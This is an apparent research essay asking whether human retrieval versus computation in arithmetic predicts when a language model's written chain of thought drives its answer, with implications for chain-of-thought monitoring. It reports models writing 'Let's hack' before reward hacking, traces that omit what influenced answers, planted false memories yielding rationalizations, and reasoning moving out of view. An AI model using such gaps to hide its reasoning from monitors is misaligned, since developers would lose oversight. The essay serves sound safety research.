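# Retrieval versus computation as a predictor of when a model's written reasoning matters

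## When written reasoning does the work, and when it only accompanies the answer

A large language model can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer, and the companies that build such models read that reasoning to look for misbehaviour. How useful this is depends on what the reasoning contributes to the answer, which seems to vary from question to question. A model asked for 7 × 8 will reply 56. If it first writes two sentences about seven groups of eight, they probably make no difference to the answer. Asked for 4,837 × 629, the same model may write 43,533, then 96,740, then 2,902,200, which are the products of 4,837 with 9, 20 and 600, and add them up to 3,042,473. Here the model seems to use the written steps to compute the answer, so changing one of the partial products should make the total wrong.

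Most adults know 7 × 8 by heart but need paper for harder problems. Psychologists have measured when people remember an answer and when they work it out, and what they can report afterwards in each case. The same distinction may predict when a language model's written reasoning matters.

### Tokens, traces and monitors

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. This run is called a forward pass. The new token is added to the text, and the next pass begins. The stack has the same number of layers for hard and easy questions, so a single pass has room for only a limited number of steps that depend on earlier ones. Writing gets around this limit because the lowest layers can use what the model has written when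 the next pass begins. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several safety organisations, compares the written text to working memory. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, this text is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones.

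The text that a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought (CoT), or trace. Users first got traces by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to a question. Developers now train some models, called reasoning models, to write a trace before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why these traces differ from a chat model's step-by-step explanations. A chat model's explanation has to be as helpful and harmless as the rest of its output, whereas the training of a reasoning model does not penalise the content of the trace. That training also rewards good final answers, so it favours traces that help the model reach them.

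In CoT monitoring, an automated system, usually another language model, reads the trace and flags anything suspicious so the developer can block the action or investigate. Much of the idea's appeal comes from how explicit some traces have been. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. OpenAI found in a suite of 13 evaluations that, in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the trace than with actions and final outputs alone.

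Developers now rely on written reasoning to monitor their models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, and a safety case is the structured argument a developer uses to justify training or releasing a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one frontier system typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text. It also reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

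### Remembering and working out

Psychologists who study arithmetic distinguish between retrieving an answer and computing it. Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, use the example of 5 + 7. A person can retrieve 12 directly from long-term memory, break the sum into 5 + 5 and 10 + 2, or count on seven from five. Retrieval takes a single step, while the other two strategies require the person to hold an interim result in mind before continuing.

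Retrieval means producing an answer directly from memory, without intermediate results. In a model, this memory is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Computation means producing an answer through intermediate results, each of which depends on earlier ones.

Neither definition mentions writing, which matters because a model can compute inside its layers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a model trained at first with written steps, which the trainers gradually removed. The model learned to keep the intermediate results in its internal states, and eventually multiplied with perfect accuracy without writing any steps.

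A small model needs a written trace to multiply 4,837 by 629. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested several small models on multiplication problems, making them answer immediately in at most ten tokens. Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of the two-digit by two-digit products right, but only 0.8% of the three-digit by four-digit ones, the size of the example here. Some larger models can multiply even longer numbers without a trace. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on products of two four-digit numbers, also without written reasoning. GPT-5.2 got 33% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, and Qwen3.5-397B 99.3%. Baherwani and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a ranking, since they could not control how each provider ran its model, but those differences are not enough to explain so wide a spread.

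The best models are unlikely to have memorised the products of all four-digit numbers, because there are 81 million ordered pairs. Presumably they compute the product without writing anything down. Whether a problem needs a written trace therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, and can change when the next model comes out.

Whether a model retrieves or computes also depends on how familiar the problem is. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one style and another that has seen ten thousand. The next problem may require multi-step work from the first model, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. They reserve "memorization" for near-exact reproduction and call the pattern-completing case "comprehension". The broader term "retrieval" covers both, as long as the model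 uses no intermediate results. The human counterpart is the strategy shift, in which people who practice a given problem go from using a procedure to retrieving the answer.

Psychologists call this demand cognitive load, which *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* (Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues, 2018) defines as the total working-memory resources that a learning task requires. Load depends on the person as well as the task. A beginner writing a French sentence has to keep track of genders, plurals and verb endings, each of which affects the others, while a fluent speaker retrieves the whole pattern from long-term memory as one unit. Retrieval uses less working memory than a procedure, but Cragg and colleagues found that children and adults used working memory whichever strategy they chose.

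The nearest equivalent of working-memory load for a model is the share of its computation that passes through text. By that measure, 7 × 8 puts almost no load on any current model, while 4,837 × 629 puts a heavy load on Gemma-4-E2B and perhaps very little on GPT-5.5. The analogy is a loose inference, because people run short of working memory, whereas a model usually has plenty of room to write and is limited by its number of layers.

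### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers who ask whether a trace is faithful do not always mean the same thing. Some mean necessity, which is how much accuracy falls when the model must answer without a trace. Others mean constraint, which is how often the answer changes when someone changes a step of the trace. Still others mean disclosure, which is whether the factors that influenced the answer appear in the trace. Necessity and constraint concern the trace's causal effect on the answer, while disclosure concerns what the trace contains, so there is no reason to expect a trace to score similarly on all three.

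A model's reasoning trace can be necessary for a correct answer and still omit a fact that influenced it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a difficult diagnosis task and selected the cases where the trace was clearly necessary because the model had less than a 1% chance of naming the right disease without it. They then compared the model's answers with and without a given fact about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the traces almost never mentioned that influence.

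Bürger and colleagues suggest how a model could need its trace and still leave out something that mattered. Suppose the model cannot convert laboratory values into familiar units without writing, but can then take account of the patient's age in a single forward pass. The trace would contain the unit conversion but could omit the influence of age, which a monitor would want to know about.

A written trace can also improve answers without constraining them. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, put factual questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and replaced its trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 0.206 with no trace to 0.262 with the repeated sentence. The extra tokens helped, apparently by giving the model more forward passes in which to work, even though they contained no reasoning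 steps that could have steered the answer. Real traces raised accuracy further, so their content also matters.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a trace had no effect on the answer because it doesn't mention something that influenced the answer. Many experiments plant a hint in the question and label a trace unfaithful if it omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, re-examined traces labeled this way and found that in some models more than half passed other tests of faithfulness. They also found that a hint can change the answer through the trace even when the trace never mentions the hint.

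### Thinking aloud from need and from habit

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might be worth monitoring. One is necessity, since on some tasks a model cannot reach the answer without writing out its reasoning. The other is propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring mainly on necessity. On a hard enough task, a transformer has to use its trace as working memory, and people can read that trace by default because the model learned to write from human language. A model's propensity to reason in writing when it doesn't have to is also useful, but a training penalty on long traces could weaken it, as could the model's awareness that someone is reading. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far came from necessity and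 how much from propensity. They also leave open whether the most serious harms would require difficult reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues, also in 2025, made a related distinction between CoT as computation and CoT as rationalization. As Bürger and colleagues summarise the argument, earlier studies found that monitors failed on tasks for which the model did not need its trace. On those tasks, the trace could be a justification written after the model had settled on an answer internally. When the task is hard enough, the trace becomes part of the computation, and the model has to show its reasoning to succeed.

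Propensity and rationalization are different, though both concern traces that the model could do without. A rationalization offers reasons that did not produce the answer, but a model that writes out steps from habit may still be accurately describing how it reached its answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, deliberately produced rationalizations. They trained models to memorize a wrong answer to a question, then asked the question and let the models reason. Sometimes a model gave the planted answer with a trace that argued for it. Because the researchers had planted the answer, they had good grounds for saying that it came from memory and that the argument hadn't produced it. These rationalizations were more common in models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's traces than in models trained by reinforcement, which rewards correct answers.

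### The hypothesis

These distinctions suggest that when a model can retrieve an answer, removing or altering its trace will tend not to change that answer. When the answer takes more dependent steps than the model can carry out without writing, it should tend to depend causally on the trace, and a monitor that reads the trace should predict the model's behaviour better. If so, one could use the task and the model to estimate how far to trust a monitor before reading any traces.

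The claim that models sometimes need written reasoning to reach an answer comes from Korbak and colleagues and from Emmons and colleagues. The parallel with human strategies is an inference, as is the general claim that retrieval predicts when the reasoning only accompanies the answer. Wang and colleagues come closest to covering the whole argument. They planted false memories and also added misleading cues to the end of reasoning traces, such as a remark that a reliable expert favours another option. Both manipulations changed answers in every setting, so memory and reasoning seem to act together, and dividing questions cleanly into retrieval and computation is too simple.

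The false memories worked less well in mathematics and logic than elsewhere, which fits the hypothesis, but so did the misleading cues. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were more confident in their original reasoning. One could equally expect tampering to do more damage where the answer depends on the trace. The experiment cannot decide between these interpretations, because adding an expert's opinion at the end leaves every step of the working intact.

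Several findings would count against the hypothesis, and some already exist. One is that traces can help with pure recall. Gekhman and colleagues asked mostly for single facts that required no derivation, and the models still did better with a trace. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones. Some facts are evidently harder to retrieve than others. People similarly take longer over 9 × 8 than over 2 × 3, and one explanation given in *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* is that the larger product is harder to retrieve from memory. The prediction that traces are decorative is therefore safest for answers that are easy to retrieve.

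The hypothesis would also be less plausible if models that fail without a trace gave the same answer after someone altered a step the answer should depend on. We could then infer little about whether a trace constrains the answer from the fact that the model needs it. The diagnosis experiment is already a counterexample to any version of the hypothesis in which a necessary trace must disclose everything that influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues propose more narrowly that monitoring should become reliable when whatever is being monitored, rather than some other part of the task, itself takes a long enough run of consecutive forward passes.

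A different difficulty is that models are getting better at computing without writing. OpenAI found that models that predict text better also reason better without a written trace, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers saw less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. These observations don't refute the hypothesis, under which the need for a trace already depends on the model. But a task that one model can do only by writing out its reasoning may not require writing from its successor, so any forecast based on the task has to be made again for each new model.

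## Alphabet arithmetic: how people move from a procedure to memory

People also outgrow the need for a procedure, and with a suitable task psychologists can observe this within a few weeks. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, used arithmetic on letters, which put adults roughly where children are when they learn to add. Ordinary addition is unsuitable because adults already know that 5 + 7 is 12, and nobody can say how often they have seen it.

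A typical question was whether E + 5 = J is true or false, where the digit gives the number of letters to move along the alphabet. Beginners count F, G, H, I, J, reach the letter in the question, and answer "true". For E + 5 = K, the count still ends at J, so the answer is "false". Counting takes 400 to 500 milliseconds per letter, on top of about a second for everything else, so a beginner needs well over a second more for a +5 problem than for a +2 problem. Remembering an answer should take no longer for larger digits, so the digit's effect on response time helps show whether someone is counting or remembering.

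Each of Logan's subjects practised on ten letters, either A to J or K to T. Every letter appeared with each of the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, in both a true and a false equation, which made 80 problems. Over 12 sessions the subjects saw each problem 72 times. Average response times fell from as long as 4.3 seconds early on to as little as 0.8 seconds, and by the twelfth session the digit hardly affected them.

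In a thirteenth session, after 5,760 practice trials, the subjects switched to the half of the alphabet they had not practised. Their times rose sharply and they went back to counting, with each extra letter again adding about 400 milliseconds. Practice had mostly taught them a set of answers. If it had made them better at counting through the alphabet, at least some of the gain should have carried over, since counting on from K is much the same task as counting on from A.

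### A race between counting and remembering

Logan's explanation, the instance theory, rests on three assumptions about memory. Paying attention to a problem is enough to store it, whether or not the person is trying to learn. It is also enough to bring back whatever the person has already stored about that problem. Each encounter leaves its own record, called an instance, so someone who has met E + 5 = J thirty times has thirty separate instances rather than one strong memory.

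When the problem comes up again, the person starts to count, and all the instances start to come back at the same time. Whichever finishes first supplies the response. In this theory, practice speeds up responses only by adding instances, since the quickest of fifty is likely to come back sooner than the quickest of five. Counting and the retrieval of any single instance take as long on the last day as on the first.

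Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that counting takes 2 seconds on average and that a single instance takes 20 seconds to come back. Suppose also that all these times follow exponential distributions, which means that a process is as likely to finish in the next moment however long it has already been running. Counting then finishes at a rate of 1/2 per second and each instance at a rate of 1/20. The rates of independent exponential processes add up, so *n* instances together have a rate of *n*/20. The probability that memory finishes first is its share of the total rate:

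(*n*/20) / (*n*/20 + 1/2) = *n* / (*n* + 10)

The average response time is one divided by the total rate, or 20 / (*n* + 10) seconds.

| Earlier exposures (*n*) | Memory finishes first | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 s |
| 10 | 50% | 1.0 s |
| 30 | 75% | 0.5 s |
| 90 | 90% | 0.2 s |

Retrieving a single instance is ten times slower than counting, but after ten exposures memory supplies half the answers. The change is gradual, and counting still finishes first one time in ten after 90 exposures. Logan ran simulations with less convenient distributions and got similar results. Averaged over all the settings, the procedure finished first 21% of the time after 16 presentations and 16% after 32. Logan adds that people may at some point decide to trust their memory and stop counting.

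The theory also accounts for the shape of the learning curve. In a great many tasks, from rolling cigars to proving theorems in geometry, people improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists describe this with the power law of practice:

RT = *a* + *bN*^(−*c*)

Here RT is the response time and *N* the number of practice trials. The constant *a* is the time that practice cannot remove, *b* is the most time that practice can save, and *c* sets the rate of learning. For true +2 problems, Logan's best fit had *a* = 384 milliseconds, *b* = 2,052 milliseconds and *c* = 0.317. This gives response times of about 2.4 seconds on the first trial, 1.4 on the tenth and 0.9 on the seventy-second, so the first nine repetitions reduced the response time about twice as much as the next 62.

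Logan proved that, for a broad class of distributions, the fastest of *N* instances gets faster according to a power law as *N* grows. The standard deviation of the response times should also shrink, with the same exponent *c*. No rival theory had predicted this, and the data for the digits 2, 3 and 4 fit the prediction reasonably well.

The +5 problems did not fit, because their curve had a kink after about 24 presentations, where learning suddenly sped up. Several subjects said they had set out to memorise these problems because they were the hardest. Logan had done the same as a pilot subject, remembering A + 5 = F as the psychologist A. F. Sanders and E + 5 = J as E. J. Gibson. Fitting one curve before the kink and another after it reduced the typical error for true equations from 206 to 90 milliseconds. Logan concluded that people had moved from a poor way of remembering to a better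 one. This explanation is consistent with the general idea of the theory but not with the strict version, in which only the number of instances changes.

### Pound arithmetic

In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) thought the kink had a simpler cause. To make it easier to see, Rickard taught students an invented operation with a longer procedure. To solve 4 # 17, one subtracts 4 from 17 to get 13, adds 1 to get 14, and adds that to 17 to get 31. Each student practised 12 problems 90 times each, half in this form and half with the middle number missing. On a third of the trials, students then reported whether they had used the procedure, remembered the answer or done something else. Such reports may not always be reliable, but here the response times agreed with them.

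At the start, the procedure took about 13 seconds. By about the 60th exposure, the students said they were remembering nearly every answer, and by the end of practice, remembering an answer took around 1.2 seconds. In 41% of cases, a student used the procedure for a given problem up to some point and only memory after that. In most of the other cases, the student last used the procedure only a few rounds of practice after first answering from memory.

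Rickard's response times, plotted together, departed from the power law in the same way as the times for Logan's +5 problems. But when Rickard separated the trials by strategy, the times for the procedure followed one power curve and the times for retrieval followed another, so the departure came from mixing the two strategies. If a student uses the procedure on a proportion *P* of trials, the average time is *P* times the procedure's average plus (1 − *P*) times retrieval's average. As *P* falls from one to zero, the overall average drops steeply, even though neither strategy suddenly becomes faster.

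One student never switched to memory. He reported using the procedure almost throughout, and his times followed an ordinary power curve with no bend. He was among the fastest of the 19 at the beginning and the slowest at the end.

He got faster at the procedure, which is hard to reconcile with the strict instance theory's assumption that the procedure's speed stays the same. The other students also got faster. In the last rounds in which they still used the procedure with any frequency, it took them about 3.6 seconds, down from 13.

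Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged the power law itself in 2000. As Anglim (2011) recounts, they reanalysed many sets of practice data and found that exponential curves usually fitted individual people better, and that the power curve was a by-product of averaging. This weakens any argument that depends on the exact curve within each strategy. Rickard's main point still holds, because mixing a slow strategy with a fast one will distort the overall average whichever curve describes each strategy.

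### Race or choice

In Rickard's own account, the component power laws theory, people choose one strategy near the start of each trial and carry out only that one, rather than racing the procedure against memory retrieval. Practice strengthens a single representation of each problem instead of adding separate instances.

According to Rickard, people must choose between computing an answer and recalling it because they can complete only one retrieval from memory at a time, and computing is itself a series of retrievals. Someone working out 4 # 17 remembers that 17 − 4 is 13, then that 13 + 1 is 14, and so on. When the problem appears, the full answer, 31, competes with 13, the result of the first step, and retrieving either one suppresses the other.

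Average response time is one way to tell a race from a choice. In the invented numbers, counting alone and memory alone each take 2 seconds on average after ten exposures. In a race, the average response takes 1 second, because whichever finishes first supplies the answer. If the person has to pick one and wait for it, the average is still 2 seconds.

The two theories also make different predictions about long procedures. In the race theory, if counting took 4 seconds instead of 2, memory would finish first with probability *n* / (*n* + 5), reaching 50% after five exposures instead of ten. People should therefore abandon a slow procedure sooner. In Rickard's theory, only the first step competes with memory, so the number of later steps makes no difference.

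Rickard tested this with alphabet arithmetic, using the digits 3, 5 and 7. The +7 problems took longest to count, but the number of steps had no detectable effect on when people stopped counting. Across all of practice, they reported remembering the answer on 79.4% of +3 problems, 79.1% of +5 and 79.9% of +7. Once they remembered the answers, they were as fast on +7 problems as on +3. This counts heavily against a simple race between counting and memory. It also suggests that the length of a procedure may be a poor predictor of whether a person will use it.

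The best evidence for the race came from participants' own reports. In Compton and Logan's 1991 experiment, people doing alphabet arithmetic could say that they had counted, remembered, or done both at the same time. They chose "both" on 24% of problems, mostly in the middle of practice, and their response times on those problems fell between those for counting and remembering, as they would in a race. But when Compton and Logan offered more options, including trying to remember first and then counting, reports of doing both at once fell to 9%, and about half the participants never reported it. Rickard suspects that people had used "both" for trials they could not describe.

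*The temporal dynamics of strategy execution in cognitive skill learning* (Bajic and Rickard, 2009) later introduced a task that reveals which strategy people use on every trial, without asking them, and how long each step takes. People saw a number such as 21 and silently counted upwards, pressing the space bar with each count, until the computer told them to stop. They then said the number they had reached, for example 32. The same starting number always led to the same answer, so people gradually learned the pairs. Anyone who said "32" before finishing the count must have remembered it.

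If memory and counting ran in parallel, the answer should often have come to mind partway through the count. Bajic and Rickard calculated from each person's counting speed that this should have happened on about 86% of the early trials on which people answered from memory, but it happened on about 10%. They also found that in the last few trials before someone first answered a problem from memory, the first key press came later and later, until the delay exceeded 800 milliseconds, while the remaining presses kept their normal pace. Apparently people tried to remember the answer first and started counting only when they failed or didn't trust the result.

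This settles the matter in favour of choice for arithmetic and other procedures that consist of retrievals, but not for all procedures. *The temporal dynamics of strategy execution* found that when the procedure was a simple physical action with no counting, people could do some of the later steps while retrieving the answer.

If memory and the procedure race, a person could be working through the steps when the answer comes from memory, and the steps would then contribute nothing. The experiments suggest that this seldom happens in mental arithmetic. People who remember the answer mostly don't begin the procedure, so if they are going through the steps, they probably need them. A model may write out steps even when it doesn't need them. Steps are therefore better evidence of computation in a person than in a model. This comparison is an inference, because the psychologists were not writing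 about language models.

### How people decide whether to trust their memory

In Robert Siegler's account of how people choose a strategy, which he developed from studies of children's arithmetic, people always try memory first. Each problem has links of varying strength to one or more possible answers. A child might link 3 + 4 to 7 with a strength of 0.6 and to 8 with a strength of 0.2. The child also has a confidence criterion, the minimum strength an answer must have before the child will state it. This child says "7" if the criterion is 0.5 but counts if it is 0.7. Two people with identical memories can therefore use different strategies, and a person will state a wrong answer as readily as a right one if its link is strong enough.

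Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter argued that people decide earlier than this, before they have tried to remember anything, by relying on a feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is somewhere in memory. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the experiment. People saw a two-digit multiplication or addition problem and had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. They then had 1.4 seconds to start speaking if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. The 850 milliseconds were too short for anyone to retrieve the answer before choosing, but people could usually remember it when they had chosen to retrieve and usually couldn't when they had chosen to calculate.

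Reder and Ritter then changed the operation, so that someone who had practised 27 × 16 might see 27 + 16. People were as likely to choose retrieval for these altered problems as for the originals, although they had never learned the answers. *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing* (1992) therefore concludes that an early feeling of knowing comes from familiarity with the terms of the question and not from partly recalling the answer.

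Siegler's account could explain this if people mistook the altered problem for the original and partly recalled the original's answer, which would mean they were still trying memory first. Schunn and colleagues designed an experiment to rule this out. They showed people some problems many times but let them answer on only two of every seven occasions. On the other five, the screen went blank as soon as the person chose between retrieving and calculating. The problems became familiar, but people's memory of the answers stayed weak. If people judged by the answer, they should have kept choosing to calculate. Instead, the more often they had seen a problem, the more often they chose to retrieve. In a second experiment, familiarity had the same effect a day later.

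The set-up may have encouraged rash choices. A correct answer from memory earned 50 points and a correct calculation only 5, and people had to choose within 850 milliseconds, which few have to do in ordinary life. However, Schunn and colleagues cite earlier work in which Reder found that people who simply answered a question took as long as people who first reported a strategy and then answered. People therefore seem to spend time choosing a strategy even when nobody asks them to.

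The two accounts are probably compatible. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that familiarity shapes the feeling of knowing early on, and that what a person can bring to mind affects it later, provided the question was familiar enough to make searching worthwhile. This view would explain the pause in the counting experiment. The person sees a number that has started to look familiar, tries to remember the answer, fails, and starts counting almost a second late.

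### People learn the item, not the operation

Familiarity misleads people about 27 + 16 because a stored answer belongs to one particular problem. Rickard measured how specific this memory is by showing the students, at the end of practice, their old problems, new problems of the same kind, and reversed versions of the old ones. Someone who had practised 4 # 17 = ? might now see 4 # ? = 31. Students got 2.4% of the old problems wrong, 28.4% of the new ones and 25% of the reversed ones. They mostly went back to the procedure for the reversed problems, even though these contained the same three numbers as problems they had solved 90 times. Remembering that 4 and 17 give 31 helped them little or not at all to get from 4 and 31 to 17.

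Practised rules can also work in one direction only, so poor transfer does not prove that people are remembering answers. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, mention programmers who practised either reading or writing code and were much better at the one they had practised, though a later study found some carry-over. Rickard's new problems are stronger evidence of memory because they ran in the practised direction and required the same procedure. The students took about 8 seconds on them, compared with 13 seconds per problem at the very beginning, so they had become somewhat faster at the procedure itself, perhaps partly because they no longer had to consult the instruction sheet. But they needed only 1.2 seconds when they remembered the answer.

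An arithmetic problem can therefore be a retrieval task or a computation task, depending on how much the person has practiced it. A student at the end of Rickard's experiment remembers the answer to 4 # 17 but has to work out 5 # 18. The operation is the same and the numbers are no harder, but the student has seen the first problem 90 times and the second never. Barrouillet and Fayol (1998) studied the same contrast in *From algorithmic computing to direct retrieval* by giving second and twelfth graders the same small additions and subtractions with numbers and with letters. A twelfth grader has been adding 3 to 5 for years but has rarely had to add 3 to E.

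Learning depends on the number of exposures to each problem. Logan points out that psychologists often plot learning against sessions, which hides this. An hour spread over 80 problems gives each one much less practice than an hour spent on 12, so the longer list looks harder to learn even if people learn every item at the same rate per exposure.

For a language model, the corresponding figure would be how often a problem occurred in its training text, which outsiders rarely know. The comparison is also loose because people in these experiments remembered exact problems, whereas a model can also complete a familiar pattern. And a model that stops writing steps may still be computing the answer inside its layers rather than recalling it. Logan's thirteenth session suggests testing this with problems of the same kind that the model cannot have seen before. A model that had only stored answers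 should fail on these if it isn't allowed to write, because it couldn't fall back on counting.

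## Mental arithmetic: when people can say how they reached an answer

In Rickard's experiments, students said whether they had worked out an answer or remembered it, and the analysis assumed these reports were accurate. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust such reports. A model's trace also looks like an account of how it reached its answer, so it is useful to know when people's accounts of their own thinking are accurate.

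### What leaves steps to report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people can report what they pay attention to because it passes through working memory, which they call short-term memory. Working memory holds perhaps four familiar items at a time, so new items soon push out old ones. Some items reach long-term memory before being pushed out, and people can sometimes recall them later.

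When an adult adds 3 and 4, working memory might hold the 3, the 4, the plus sign and then the 7. The adult looks up the answer in long-term memory, and nothing between the question and the answer reaches working memory, so there are no steps to report. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 would at various points hold the 7, the 45, a carried 3 and the intermediate product 315 in working memory before arriving at 765, so they can say how they did it.

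Ericsson (1987), in *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement*, gives a transcript of someone multiplying 36 by 24 while thinking aloud. The person says that 4 times 6 is 24, carries the 2, and continues through 144 and 720 to 864, much as one would on paper. But the person doesn't say how they knew that 4 times 6 is 24. People can report the steps of a procedure, but not how they retrieved the facts it uses. Ericsson and Simon expected working memory to register steps that last a second or two, but nothing shorter.

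Some retrieval does leave steps that people can report, as when someone who can't quite remember a name tries one cue after another for tens of seconds. Some procedures stop leaving steps once people have practised them enough. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which means translating it into machine instructions in advance instead of interpreting it line by line. The compiled program typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results can no longer be inspected. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1966 experiment by Dean and Martin in which people learned pairs of items, often with the help of a linking item from an earlier list. People who practised for ten extra trials reported fewer of these links.

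The way an experimenter asks also matters. Thinking aloud seems to slow people down without changing how they solve a problem. Ericsson describes an analysis which found that, after subtracting the time spent speaking, people who thought aloud were as fast as people who worked in silence. Asking people to justify each step does seem to change how they solve the problem, because they have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. Leading questions are also risky, because anyone can say yes when asked whether they used a certain subgoal. A person who describes the subgoal without prompting probably did use it.

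### Reasons that people supply afterwards

Three years before Ericsson and Simon's paper, Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. It is generally accepted that people can't say how they recall a simple fact, such as their mother's maiden name, which usually comes to them at once. Nisbett and Wilson made the bolder claim that people also can't observe how they judge, choose or solve problems, and that they don't notice this because they can always think of a plausible reason for what they did.

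In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Some pairs were meant to suggest particular answers. "Ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make people think of Tide. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all the students could remember them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

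In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson also cited a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and that the real hint had not.

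Some of the explanations people gave in these studies may have been correct. If 10% of students would have given the intended answers without learning the word pairs, the pairs made no difference to about half of the students who learned them and gave those answers. A student who said they answered "Tide" because it was the best-known detergent may well have been right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their cues may have been only one cause among several, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say that their studies don't show that people could never report accurately.

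Ericsson and Simon replied that inaccurate reports arise when people are asked about something they never attended to. They can't remember it, so they guess. Ericsson gives the example of asking people for a word that begins with "a". Many say "apple" and report that it simply came to mind. If asked why they said "apple", they may suggest that they learned the word along with the alphabet. Ericsson agrees with Nisbett and Wilson that this guess is no better than a guess about someone else's behaviour.

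Ericsson and Simon also point out that in Maier's results, the people who didn't remember the hint were those who said the solution came to them in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step reported the hint.

The two sides disagree less about mental arithmetic than about shoppers' choices. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can often describe the intermediate results of a series of mental operations, and a partial product is one such result. Most of their evidence concerns disclosure, or whether people mention what influenced them. A person could correctly report every partial product in 17 × 45 and still not know why they started with the 7.

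Reports also tend to be accurate when people give them during a task. In a card-sorting experiment that Dulany and O'Connell analysed in 1963, people stated a rule before placing each card and departed from what they had said on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice to rely on such a record for what it contains but not for what it omits. The same advice seems sensible for people's accounts of their arithmetic, which can leave out a great deal without being false.

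### Arithmetic with a full working memory

If procedures keep intermediate results in working memory and retrieval does not, a second task that fills working memory should disrupt procedures more than retrieval. Psychologists can test this without relying on people's accounts of how they solved each problem.

In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg (2014) told adults which strategy to use for a series of additions. In their second experiment, students retrieved the answers, broke the sums into easier ones or counted, while saying random letters aloud once a second. Saying random letters takes constant attention because people have to avoid familiar sequences such as "a, b, c". It slowed all three strategies, especially counting. Remembering the positions of four dots instead had a smaller effect.

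Counting is probably disrupted most because a person has to keep track of so much. To solve 9 + 4, they have to update the running total (10, 11, 12, 13) and remember how many counts they have made. The effect on retrieval is harder to explain. Hubber and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Imbo and Vandierendonck in which holding and repeating strings of letters interfered with counting and decomposition but not with retrieval.

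Cragg and colleagues tested 83 children aged 9 to 14 and 39 young adults, again telling them which strategy to use. In one version of the second task, boxes on the screen turned red one at a time. In the easy condition, people clicked whenever a particular box turned red. In the demanding condition, they clicked whenever the red box was the same as the one two turns earlier, so they had to keep updating their memory. The difference between the two conditions shows the cost of using working memory, separately from the cost of doing two things at once. The adults took the following times on average:

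| Strategy | Sums alone | With the easy task | With the demanding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2.34 s | 2.45 s | 2.99 s |
| Decomposition | 1.45 s | 1.68 s | 2.04 s |
| Retrieval | 0.82 s | 1.04 s | 1.30 s |

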